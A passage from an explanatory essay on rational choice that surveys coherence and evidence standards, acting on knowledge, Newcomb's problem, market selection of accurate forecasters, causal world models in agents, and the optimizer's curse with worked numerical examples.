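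The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood has suggested that ignoring the evidence is itself a kind of incoherence, which would make the distinction unnecessary. Fogal and Worsnip answer with an example. Suppose the evidence in August 2020 did not support being 95 percent sure that Joe Biden would be president the following year. One person overestimates the evidence and becomes 95 percent sure. Another sees that the evidence is too weak but becomes 95 percent sure anyway. The second person has a problem that the first doesn't, whatever we call it.

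Savage's axioms are requirements of coherence. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is incoherent whatever the evidence, and so is someone who gives a proposition a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5. The demand for coherence doesn't determine which attitude should change in either case. Fogal and Worsnip make this point with Huckleberry Finn, who believes that he ought not to help Jim escape from slavery but intends to help him. Huck could become coherent by giving up either the intention or the belief. Similarly, the cook who uses the saucer at p = 0.9 could become coherent by switching to the bowl, but it would be better to check the date on the box.

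This seems the best account of the dispute over whether rational choice depends on beliefs or evidence, because it explains why each standard looked right in some cases and hopeless in others. It lets Savage's definition stand as a definition of one kind of rationality.

Reasonableness is harder to define precisely, because we have to say which evidence counts. In an example that Lord adapts from Broome, a waiter tells Lois that her fish contains salmonella. A renowned food scientist has told her that salmonella is harmless, so she eats the fish. Lois has been told the fact that should stop her, yet it seems reasonable for her to eat it. Lord argues that a fact counts against her only if she knows how to use it as a reason, which requires that she be disposed to respond to it.

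Fogal and Worsnip object that this excuses too many people. They invent a second diner, Lewis, who thinks bacteria can't hurt him because they are "natural", although he has been ill from spoiled food and knows what scientists think. If Lewis isn't disposed to respond to the waiter's warning, Lord's condition excuses him as well. It even excuses a flat-earther who is completely immune to evidence, though that immunity ought to make matters worse.

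Probabilities make these cases easier. We can ask how likely Lois is to fall ill given all her evidence, including the scientist's assurance, rather than whether the salmonella taken by itself is a reason that she has. Illness is not very likely given her evidence, but quite likely given Lewis's. It is harder to say what probabilities a body of evidence supports. If Savage was right that reasonable people can disagree about this, a range of probabilities for the egg may be permissible.

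### Acting only on what one knows

A stricter view is that people should act only on what they know. John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action* (2008), argue that when a choice depends on whether a proposition is true, it is appropriate to treat that proposition as a reason for acting if and only if you know it. A lottery example shows the appeal of this view. Suppose you hold one of a thousand tickets for a $5,000 prize, and you sell it for a cent, reasoning that it will lose. It almost certainly will, but you don't know that it will, and selling it for a cent is a mistake because it is worth $5 on average.

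On this view, an agent has to know something about the consequences of its acts to choose rationally. This makes rational choice depend on the facts again, because nobody can know what isn't true. The drinker in the bar doesn't know that the glass contains gin and so shouldn't treat this as a reason to drink. Someone at the next table with the same evidence and a real gin and tonic may well know that their glass contains gin.

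Hawthorne and Stanley account for uncertainty by letting people act on what they know about probabilities. Jill doesn't know whether drug B or drug C would kill John, but she knows that, as far as she can tell, each is equally likely to be the fatal one. She can use these probabilities to calculate expected utility and so choose drug A. Likewise, the drinker in the bar can act on the knowledge that, relative to the evidence, the glass very probably contains gin. So their view can fit expected utility theory quite well, as long as "what one knows" includes probabilities.

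It fits less well when someone does know the relevant fact. In a case Jessica Brown published in 2008, a surgeon decides in the morning to remove a patient's diseased left kidney. That afternoon, with the patient under anaesthetic, she checks the notes before starting. She knows that it is the left kidney, and she is still right to check. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that she has misremembered, and that removing the wrong kidney would be a loss of a million units, while checking is a loss of one. Not checking then has an expected loss of 100.

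If knowing something gives it a probability of 1, as on Timothy Williamson's proposal that a person's evidence is whatever they know, this calculation makes no sense and the check was a waste of time. We could avoid this by saying that she doesn't know which kidney it is when so much depends on it, and Stanley has defended the idea that knowledge depends on the stakes in this way. But it would be strange if the surgeon lost her knowledge by walking into the operating theatre. The simpler answer is that she can know something and still give it a probability slightly below 1. Knowing it then doesn't by itself justify ignoring the chance that she is wrong, and what she should do depends on how large that chance is and how bad a mistake would be.

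### When agents don't know their own expected utilities

If agents may use only the probabilities they know, they need to know some, and Feldman argues that they mostly don't. He is writing about utilitarians, who used to hold that the right act is the one with the best results. Critics objected that nobody knows which act that is. Some utilitarians responded that the right act is instead the one with the highest *expected* utility, but Feldman thinks this makes the problem worse.

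Feldman asks what Jill would have to do to calculate her expected utilities. First she has to list her options. A website he consulted showed at least 24,000 prescription drugs available in the United States, and different doses and combinations bring her options to well over a million. For each option she has to list every possible outcome, and there are thousands at least. In one, the patient takes an aspirin, feels much better the next morning, and conceives a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. Jill has to give each outcome a value and a probability, multiply them, and add up the results. She has to do this for every option, and her patient would die before she finished the first.

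Feldman doesn't think it helps to let Jill use her own opinions in place of the correct values and probabilities. Jill has never thought about outcome number 23,456, so she has no opinion about it.

Some utilitarians, such as J. J. C. Smart, have replied that rough estimates are good enough, as they are in everyday life. Feldman answers that, if so, we could just as well roughly estimate which act will *actually* be best, and there was no need to bring in expected utility.

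Jackson's case shows what is wrong with this answer. Jill will choose B or C if she roughly estimates which drug is actually best, because she knows it isn't A, but she will choose A if she roughly estimates expected utility. She doesn't need exact figures, because A has the highest expected utility unless she is more than 87.5 percent sure which of the others is the cure. She can also ignore the possibility of the wicked child if she has no reason to think it more likely after one drug than after another, since it then changes every option's expected utility by the same amount. She is in effect using one of Savage's small worlds, and she runs the same risk of leaving out something that matters. Feldman himself accepts that calculating can make sense when there are few options and the success rates are easy to look up.

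In Thoma's terms, most of Feldman's argument is about expected utility as a method for deciding. He also has examples against it as a standard for judging decisions, at least as a test of whether someone deserves blame. A drunken doctor gives up on his calculations, hands over the first bottle he finds in a drawer, and happens to pick the treatment with the highest expected utility. A careful doctor does everything properly, but a burst of solar radiation disturbs his calculator and he picks a different treatment. The drunken doctor has met the standard and the careful one hasn't, yet we would blame only the drunken one. This shows that expected utility measures the choice and not how someone arrived at it.

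Another of his examples is less convincing. A young man who has never heard of expected utility takes his rabbi's advice on a minor religious matter. He is certainly blameless, but he may also have maximized expected utility given his own beliefs, since he trusts the rabbi to know what is best.

The remaining objection is that an agent may have no definite probabilities or values for some outcomes. A constructivist can reply that people need only have preferences. But Jill may have no preference between two obscure drugs either, which violates completeness. She then has something more like a set of probabilities and utilities, as in the version of Blume and colleagues' theory that allows incomplete preferences. More than one choice may then be acceptable.

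Feldman's objection also counts against the evidence-relative standard. Suppose Jill has a file of trial data that shows almost conclusively which of B and C is the cure, but it would take her a day to analyse and she has five minutes. She knows that, on the evidence in the file, one of these two drugs has by far the highest expected utility, but she doesn't know which. She should obviously still give A. This is the same as the original drug case, except that the information she can't use is now in her own evidence.

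One could reply that evidence counts only once a person can use it. Kiesewetter understands available evidence as what someone would take into account if they used their rational capacities appropriately, and Jill couldn't get through the file in five minutes even if she used hers ideally. One could also let her be uncertain about what the data imply, as Lipman does with a person who can't work out a remote digit of the square root of 2. Either way, the standard has to allow for the limits of her reasoning as well as her information.

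Zimmerman (2006) defends a refined version of the expected-value view in *Is Moral Obligation Objective or Subjective?*, and accepts that there may be no very helpful answer for people who ask what they ought to do when they don't know what they ought to do. If he is right, the objection that people often can't apply the fact-relative standard isn't decisive. The miners and Jill's drugs are a better objection, because in those cases people who aim at the act that is in fact best will take risks they can see are not worth taking.

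## Judging choices by how well they turn out

The miners case shows what can go wrong when people aim at the act that is in fact best, but it doesn't count against judging a habit by its results over many occasions. If such floods came every year, rescuers who always closed gate 3 would save far more men than rescuers who guessed. Some psychologists, economists and writers on rationality therefore measure rationality by long-run success rather than by how well people's choices fit their beliefs. By this standard, an agent that does well might be rational without having any beliefs about consequences.

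### Rules that suit their surroundings

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls a rule of thumb ecologically rational if it does well in the environment where people use it. One of his examples is a rule for catching a ball that is already high in the air. The fielder watches the ball and runs so that the angle of gaze stays constant. Fielders who do this arrive where the ball comes down without predicting where it will land, so they don't need to calculate the effects of its speed, its spin and the wind.

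We can judge the cook's breakfasts in the same way. On average, "always use a saucer" is a better rule than using the bowl for customers of the shop where three in ten eggs are rotten, and a slightly worse one for customers of the shop where only one in ten is. The cook's reasons make no difference, because someone who uses a saucer because their grandmother did gets the same breakfasts as someone who has counted the rotten eggs.

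Gigerenzer thinks that consistency axioms like Savage's apply only in small worlds, where the agent can list everything that might happen. Elsewhere, a simple rule may beat a calculation. He often cites a 2009 study in which Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 methods of calculating the best mix of investments with dividing the money equally. None of the 14 did consistently better than equal division. The methods relied on estimates of how each investment would perform, and errors in those estimates roughly cancelled out the gains from the calculations.

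This is good evidence against putting rough estimates into the expected-utility formula as if they were certain. It is weaker evidence against the formula itself, since an investor who allowed for the unreliability of the estimates might well divide the money equally too. But Gigerenzer is right that consistency doesn't guarantee success. The cook who considered only two hypotheses was consistent, but became almost certain of the wrong one and kept losing eggs.

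Ecological rationality is incomplete as a definition of rational choice because people often don't know which environment they are in. A cook who has just moved to a new town has to choose a rule before learning anything about the local eggs. A cook who thinks the two kinds of shop are equally likely can expect an average of 8.6 points of utility from the saucer rule and 8 from the bowl rule, so the saucer rule is the better choice. This comparison still uses expected utility, but applies it to rules instead of acts.

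### What "winning" has to mean

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, judged rationality solely by success. His slogan was "Rational agents should WIN", by which he meant that they should get whatever they want, which can include other people's happiness. He proposed finding out which agents end up with the most, developing a theory to explain why, and using that theory to decide what is reasonable.

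Taken literally, the slogan implies that a lottery winner is rational and a sensible cook who gets a bad egg is irrational. Yudkowsky ruled this out in a follow-up, *Rationality is Systematized Winning* (2009), where he wrote that we should reconsider what we call rational if an "irrational" agent does better "on a systematic and predictable basis". "Systematic" excludes luck, and "predictable" means that the loser could have seen in advance that another way of choosing would do better. In ordinary cases, this standard favors the same choices as maximizing expected utility with accurate probabilities. For example, buying lottery tickets counts as a losing habit even though some buyers win.

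In 2023 Yudkowsky restated the idea as a limit on how rational people can claim to have been, given how well they did. This is easier to defend, because it treats success as evidence of rationality rather than its definition. A trading company that loses money year after year can't keep saying that its expected profits were excellent. Its losses suggest that its expectations were unreasonable, a fault that Savage's axioms don't rule out. *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, a later essay on the forum LessWrong, complains that people tend to drop the word "systematized" from the slogan.

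*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* raises a harder objection. Suppose a demon scans people's brains and tortures everyone who is more than minimally rational. Irrational people then do better systematically and predictably, but this doesn't make them rational. Yudkowsky had already agreed that a powerful being could reward a gene or a particular way of thinking. He claimed only that a rational agent should never envy another agent's "mere choices", meaning choices that bring the same reward whatever reasoning leads to them. To apply this test, we have to know which rewards come from a person's choice and which come from something else about the person.

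### Newcomb's problem

People disagree about this in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or both boxes. Yesterday a very reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

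| | Predictor expected you to take one box | Predictor expected you to take both |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 90 percent of the time. By Jeffrey's formula, taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. Lewis's formula uses the probability that the million is already there, which your choice can't change, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever that probability is.

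In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells imagines two people who face this choice once a month. Eva always takes one box and usually gets $1,000,000. Casey always takes both and usually gets $1,000. Eva can ask Casey, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" She argues that people who choose as she does are richer, and that the best explanation is that they choose rationally.

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replied that people like Casey never had a chance to take a million. Their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, and they took all the money there was. Similarly, among the farmers whose soil influences their habits, those who sow seed B are richer on average only because they tend to have better soil. Wells describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people also tend to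 take only one box, people who take one box will be richer on average, but nobody would call their choice rational.

Yudkowsky answers that people can't choose their eyes, but anyone can take one box, and the predictor rewards those who do, whatever their reasons. He adds that even Lewis's side would commit to taking one box if they could do so before the prediction, since this would cause the predictor to put in the million. The philosopher James Joyce grants that people who take both boxes may wish they were the other type, but he thinks they are wishing for Eva's options, not approving of what she does with them.

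Ahmed connects the reply about opportunities with an older puzzle about free will, in which someone makes a choice unaided while a device stands ready to force the same choice if they waver. Ahmed argues that anyone who defends Casey by appealing to opportunities has to say that certain opportunities exist in such cases, even though the person seems to have had no opportunity to do otherwise.

Judging choices by winnings is harder to accept if people can see into both boxes. *Riches and Rationality* describes a game like this, and Wells discusses one in which players may look into the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. A follower of Jeffrey's formula would pay up to $799,000 not to look, because anyone who looks and follows the formula will take both boxes. People who look and then take only the opaque box, even when it is empty, become richer than the followers of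 either formula, since the predictor will rarely have left it empty for them. Wells calls this behaviour insane because it means giving up $1,000 for nothing, but someone who defines rationality by average winnings has to recommend it.

Lewis thought the dispute was a standoff. He imagined a predictor who announces a million for whichever choice is irrational by Jeffrey's formula. The announcement would make that choice the best one by the same formula, so the story is contradictory. People who accept the formula can therefore consistently deny that anyone could openly reward irrationality in this way.

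Wells thinks that wealth is evidence of rationality when everyone has had the same opportunities, and he designed a case in which wealth counts against Jeffrey's formula. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. You must take the box, either for free or for $3,000, and paying gets you nothing extra. A predictor has already guessed which you will do. If the predictor guessed you would take the box for free and it holds the cheque, the predictor turned on a light. If the predictor guessed you would pay and the box holds the bill, the predictor left the light off. Otherwise, the predictor tossed a coin to decide whether to turn on the light. You can check the light for free or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

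Suppose the predictor is never wrong and you see that the light is on. If you pay for the box, it must contain the cheque, so you gain $3,000. If you take it free, there is a one in three chance that it contains the bill, so your expected gain is about $2,667, and Jeffrey's formula favours paying. If the light is off, you can expect to lose $3,667 by paying and are certain to lose $4,000 by taking the box free, so the formula favours paying again. But before you look, taking the box free is worth $1,000 and paying for it is worth −$2,000. So a follower of Jeffrey's formula spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, and loses $1,000 a round on average. A follower of Lewis's formula looks, takes the box free anyway, and gains $1,000 a round.

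Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells has not described a decision problem in which this happens. He constructs four problems from the example and argues that followers of Jeffrey's formula do at least as well in each. Both sides are willing to treat results as evidence, but they disagree about which comparisons are fair. Adding up the winnings can't settle that disagreement, because whether a comparison is fair depends on what was up to the agent, which the two formulas treat differently.

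### Whether false beliefs cost people their wealth

In Newcomb's problem, Eva and Casey have equally accurate beliefs about the boxes. We can also ask whether people with inaccurate beliefs do worse in the long run. Economists have long hoped so, because they could then treat markets as if everyone in them were well informed. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms survive by making profits, whatever reasoning produced them. But they need only do better than their actual rivals. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) quotes his comparison with a race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf".

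Sandroni (2000) proved in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that, under certain conditions, investors who make inaccurate predictions eventually lose their wealth. Suppose that three summers in ten are dry, and two equally rich investors bet with each other on the weather every year. One correctly puts the probability of a dry summer at 0.3, and the other puts it at 0.1. Each investor's utility is the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same utility. Each dry summer multiplies the ratio of the accurate investor's wealth to the other's by 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3, and each other summer multiplies it by 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78. After a hundred summers, thirty of them dry, the accurate investor is about 4.7 million times as rich as the other. Bayes' rule uses the same arithmetic to shift probability from a worse hypothesis to a better one.

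Sandroni assumes that investors decide how much to save and have the same discount factor, the weight they give to next year's consumption compared with this year's. Some of them must make accurate predictions. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extends the result to any economy with bounded resources in which nobody could become better off without someone else becoming worse off. This includes economies with complete markets, where people can trade contracts on every possible event.

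In these economies, only discount factors and beliefs determine who keeps any wealth; attitudes to risk don't matter. A more patient investor can end up richer than a more accurate one. If the accurate investor's discount factor is 0.8 and the other's is 0.95, the accurate investor ends the same hundred summers with about a sixth of the other's wealth. When discount factors are equal, investors who learn by Bayes' rule and include the truth among their hypotheses have an advantage over those who leave it out. Among those who include it, those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate do better.

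The result can fail in incomplete markets, and all real markets are incomplete. Suppose some investors are too optimistic about an asset and push up its price. In a complete market, better-informed investors could bet against them on the events they misjudge. Without such bets, the better-informed investors may find saving so unattractive at these prices that they consume more now. Their wealth then shrinks, and the optimists end up with nearly all the wealth. But the better-informed investors made the best choice by their own values, so the example casts as much doubt on wealth as a measure of success as on the link between success and true belief.

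Kogan, Ross and colleagues found that the result holds if total resources are bounded, or if there is a limit to how much people dislike risking a given share of their wealth, but not much more generally. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari 2019) shows that when there are infinitely many traders, lucky ones with false beliefs can prosper while accurate ones disappear. Prices can still be as accurate as if the better forecasters had survived.

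### When a wrong model earns more

False beliefs can also benefit the people who hold them because of how others respond. In *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, He and Libgober (2020, revised 2025) study a population in which most people have a correct model of a game and a few have a wrong one. Everyone learns from experience, but only within their own model. He and Libgober compare the two groups' actual payoffs.

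One of their examples is a market with two firms that each decide how much to produce. Suppose the price is 14 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 2 to make. If both firms understand this, each produces 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose one firm wrongly believes that an extra unit lowers the price by only 0.5. It produces 6 units, and its well-informed rival, which expects this, cuts back to 3. The price is then 5, so the misinformed firm earns 18 and its rival earns 9. The misinformed firm concludes from this price that the price at zero output would be 9.5 instead of 14. It has no reason to notice its mistake, because 9.5 − 0.5 × 9 equals the price it observes.

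The firm is not making the best choice given that its rival produces 3 units, since it could earn 20.25 by producing 4.5. It profits because its rival expects it to produce too much and so produces less itself. As in Newcomb's problem, the reward comes from someone else's prediction of what the agent will do. If both firms had the same false belief, they would produce 4.8 units each and earn only 11.52.

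He and Libgober prove a more general result for games with finitely many strategies and situations, where players can tell which group their opponent belongs to and experience can distinguish the situations. If committing to a strategy in advance would help in at least one situation, then players with some wrong model do better than players with the correct one, as long as the wrong model is rare. Players with this wrong model have an illusion of control. They think that the outcome depends only on what they do themselves, so they stick to the strategy that is best when opponents adapt to it.

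Sometimes a wrong model has this advantage only if its holders can learn. In one example with two equally likely situations, people with the correct model succeed with an average probability of 0.35. People with an illusion of control who learn which situation they are in reach 0.4, while those with a single fixed belief can't count on more than 0.325. How well a wrong model does can also depend on how common it is. In an investment game, when people who overestimate the benefits of investing together are rare, they do worse than well-informed people. When they are common, they invest heavily with one another and earn more.

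These advantages depend on other people's reactions. He and Libgober show that no wrong model earns more than the correct one if the outcome doesn't depend on what anyone else does, as when a farmer's harvest depends only on the weather and the farmer's own choices. The advantage also disappears in a game with a single situation where opponents can see each other's strategies but not each other's groups.

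### What an agent must know to succeed reliably

A cook who always buys from the same shop can do well by habit, but Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent needs to know if its surroundings keep changing. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. With no time for trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms to judge which patients are most at risk.

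Their proof uses the points at which an agent changes its choice. Suppose a cook who always makes the better choice between the bowl and the saucer hears that somebody has replaced a share *m* of the eggs with rotten ones. As *m* rises, the cook must switch to the saucer when the chance of a good egg falls to 0.875. If this happens at *m* = 1/36, the original chance was 0.9, because 0.9 × 35/36 = 0.875. This is the true chance, not just the cook's estimate, because the cook's choices are in fact the best ones. An observer could also find out what makes eggs rot by changing other things, such as the temperature of the fridge, and seeing what the cook chooses. Richens and Everitt show that an agent's choices under all such changes determine the correct causal model of everything that affects its utility.

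The theorem makes the strong assumption that the agent knows what has changed and chooses optimally after every change that resets or shifts a variable without regard to the others, and after every random mixture of such changes. It also requires that the best choice depend on the environment, and it excludes some finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable affects how widely the results vary but not their average. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, they still determine an approximately correct causal model, though they may not reveal weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can do nearly as well as possible after such changes.

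They also assume that the agent's act doesn't influence the parts of the environment that affect its utility. This is true of the cook, who can't make an egg rotten by choosing the bowl, but not of a homeowner whose lightning rod prevents fires. The theorem therefore shows that the agent must have learned how the states of the world depend on one another, but not that it must have learned what its own acts cause. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

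In the 2025 theorem that lets an observer infer an agent's model from its choices, Richens and colleagues vary the agent's goals and leave its surroundings alone. They assume that the agent can see the whole state of its surroundings, that there are finitely many states, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent must achieve every goal of up to *n* steps with at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance of success. If *p* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, its choices then determine an estimate p̂ that satisfies

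|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For *p* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for an agent that can handle goals of 11 steps, and at most 0.024 for one that can handle goals of 1,001 steps. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything around them.

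An agent that only pursues immediate results doesn't need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, its choices don't narrow down the probability of any particular result. For example, a farmer can be right to prefer seed A to seed B whether they succeed 70 and 50 percent of the time or 20 and 10 percent. An agent with longer-term goals can still be badly wrong about rare events, because they seldom affect its success. It also needs less causal knowledge than an agent that must cope with changes in its surroundings. If two things always change together, it can often plan without knowing which causes the other.

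Richens and colleagues contrast their theorem with Savage's, which doesn't show that a consistent agent has learned anything about the world. We may even be able to assign beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts at random. Their theorem starts from how well the agent actually does, so it can show that the agent has learned about the world. If we assume instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible *by its own model*, the same method recovers that model, whether it is true or false. A farmer could therefore act perfectly rationally by a false model all his life, but he couldn't achieve a wide range of long-term goals if the model were wrong about common events.

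Success in a narrow range of circumstances is much weaker evidence that an agent's model is true. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) calls it "spurious success" when an agent reaches a good outcome with a wrong causal model. Suppose a cook believes that saucers keep eggs fresh. While three in ten eggs are rotten, the cook does well by using a saucer, and each good breakfast seems to confirm the belief. The mistake does no harm until the cook moves to a town where all the eggs are fresh and keeps washing saucers needlessly.

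## The cost of a wrong model in a single decision

In a single decision, a wrong model like the cook's belief about saucers does harm only if it leads the agent to choose a worse act than the true probabilities would. It can still give the agent false hopes, but that is a separate matter.

### Disappointment and loss

Disappointment is the expected utility of the chosen act by the agent's model, minus its expected utility by the true probabilities. Loss is the true expected utility of the best available act, minus that of the chosen one. Suppose that a good harvest is worth 100 to the farmer and a bad one nothing. The true chance of a good harvest is 0.4 with seed A and 0.5 with seed B. The farmer is right about B but may be wrong about A:

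| Farmer's probability for A | Seed sown | Value expected | True value | Disappointment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A | 70 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.51 | A | 51 | 40 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.4 (correct) | B | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | B | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The farmer loses 10 by overestimating the probability for A by 0.3, but loses nothing by underestimating it by 0.3, because B still ranks first. The loss is the same for any estimate above 0.5.

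A wrong model can also cause a loss without any disappointment. If A's true chance were 0.7 and the farmer put it at 0.4, he would sow B and get, on average, the 50 he expected. He couldn't tell from his harvests that A would have yielded 20 more on average.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect the two quantities in a study of companies that test several versions of a product and launch the most successful one. In the terms used here,

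disappointment = (value expected from the chosen act − true value of the best act) + loss

For the farmer in the first row, this is 30 = (70 − 50) + 10.

The loss also has a limit. The farmer sows A only if it looks at least as good as B, so the loss can't exceed the amount by which he overestimates A plus the amount by which he underestimates B. If both estimates are within 5 points of the truth, he can lose at most 10. A rough model is therefore often good enough, though his estimates could be much further off if he has never thought of one of the possible outcomes.

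### What "true probability" means

Someone who thinks probabilities are only opinions may object to talk of true probabilities. The harvest on this field next summer will be good or bad, and it isn't obvious what would make 0.4 the right probability.

One answer is that seed A succeeds on four in ten fields like this one. A subjectivist can accept this without believing in objective chances. Suppose the farmer thinks the order of good and bad harvests in a long series doesn't matter, so "good, bad, bad" is as probable as "bad, bad, good". The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that the farmer's probabilities then match those of someone who believes the seed has a fixed success rate but isn't sure what it is. This rate can serve as the true probability, and the farmer can be wrong about it.

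This doesn't help with a decision that resembles no others. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, define the true value of an option as the expected utility that an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. A $50,000 consulting study only estimates this value. They acknowledge an objection from 1978 that the value is still subjective, because it depends on what the decision maker knows. Loss then measures how far a choice falls short of the one the agent would make after a complete analysis, which is reasonable to measure but isn't the same as how far it falls short of the best choice given the facts.

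### The optimizer's curse

By their own probabilities, people never expect to be disappointed. But they often base their choices on estimates from a trial or a consultant's report, and take these at face value. Smith and Winkler showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average, even if each estimate is unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average).

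Suppose both seeds are really worth 50, and the farmer tests each in a trial whose result has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The higher result equals the average of the two plus half the difference between them. The average is 50 in the long run. The difference has a standard deviation of 10√2, so its average size, ignoring the sign, is 10√2 × √(2/π) ≈ 11.3. Half of this is 5.6, so the seed that looks better seems to be worth 55.6 on average. The farmer loses nothing by choosing it, since the seeds are equally good, but it will be worth 5.6 less on average than its trial result suggested.

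This is 0.56 of a standard deviation. The figure rises to 0.85 with three equally good options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, proves that the average disappointment (the chosen option's estimated value minus its true value) can't be negative, even when the options differ in value. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as the best option's, and a true value no higher. The disappointment is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate, which is zero on average.

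The curse is weaker when the options differ more. In a correction to their original figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) report results for three options whose true values are equally spaced. The unit is again the standard deviation of the errors.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
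| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The average loss instead rises and then falls as the gap grows. With no gap it is zero, because all choices are equally good. With a gap of 1, 27 percent of choices are wrong and each wrong choice loses 1 or 2, so the average loss is at least 0.27. With a gap of 3, each mistake causes a large loss, but mistakes are so rare that the average loss is only about 0.06.

The curse is also weaker when the options share errors. If the farmer's estimates for both seeds depend on the same rainfall forecast, an overly optimistic forecast raises both estimates, so choosing the higher one doesn't select for that error.

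Choosing the option with the highest estimate can be a bad decision when some estimates are less reliable than others. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes the curse as an overly optimistic estimate rather than a bad decision, which is right when all the estimates are equally reliable. A reader's comment on the online essay *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example of a bad decision with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on one box reads 50 and is almost exact. The labels on the other nine can be off by up to about 20, and the highest of them reads 60, but each of those nine boxes holds 45 coins. Someone who takes the box marked 60 gets 15 fewer coins than expected and about 5 fewer than the box marked 50 holds.

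### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with what one believed beforehand, using Bayes' rule. Suppose that before the trial, the farmer's probabilities for a seed's true value v follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. The trial gives an estimate V, whose error has a standard deviation of σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of v after the trial is proportional to

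exp[−(v − m)² ÷ 2τ² − (V − v)² ÷ 2σ²]

This is another normal distribution, so its mean is at its peak, where (v − m) ÷ τ² = (V − v) ÷ σ². Solving for v gives the corrected estimate:

m + w(V − m), where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

The correction moves the estimate towards the prior mean m, and further when the trial is less reliable. If m is 50 and both standard deviations are 10, then w is 0.5 and a result of 70 becomes 60.

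The correction can also change which seed looks best. Suppose a small trial with a standard deviation of 20 puts A at 70, and a large one with a standard deviation of 5 puts B at 60. With the same prior, w is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The corrected values are 54 for A and 58 for B, so the farmer should sow B.

If the prior is right, this removes the curse completely. The corrected estimate is the average true value of seeds with that trial result, so picking the seed with the highest estimate doesn't make that estimate too high. The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that a Bayesian therefore needs no further correction for having picked a winner. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) explains when this holds. A company needs no further correction if it tests many different changes to its product and launches the successful ones,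 but it does if it tests one change many times and counts only the successful tests.

Ben-Haim asks where the prior is supposed to come from. A wrong prior can increase the expected disappointment. Suppose both seeds are really worth 30, while the farmer's prior mean is still 50 and w is 0.5. The better trial result averages 35.6, and the correction raises it to 42.8, so the expected disappointment rises from 5.6 to 12.8. The farmer still loses nothing, because the correction treats both seeds alike.

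A wrong prior can cause a loss when some estimates are more reliable than others. In the example with the small and the large trial, suppose new seeds are really worth 80 on average, not 50. The corrected values are then 78 for A and 64 for B. A farmer who assumes an average of 50 will sow B and give up 14.

One solution is to estimate the prior from past cases. Mudd and colleagues do this for experiments at Meta, and they also shrink extreme results less than ordinary ones, in case the prior is too narrow. If the prior has a mean of zero, and the prior and the measurement error both have standard deviations of 10, the simple formula halves every estimate, but theirs turns 20 into about 11 and 100 into about 96. Their method works well if very large results usually reflect real effects, but badly if they usually come from faulty measurements.

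The best method also depends on whether the aim is to choose well or to predict well. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the uncorrected averages were best for choosing a treatment, because they use all the data for that purpose. When the treatments were similar, cross-fitting gave the most accurate forecasts on average. It uses one part of the data to choose a winner and another part to estimate its value. A farmer may not need any correction to choose which seed to sow, but probably needs one to forecast the harvest's income for the bank.

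### Choosing with a model that may be wrong

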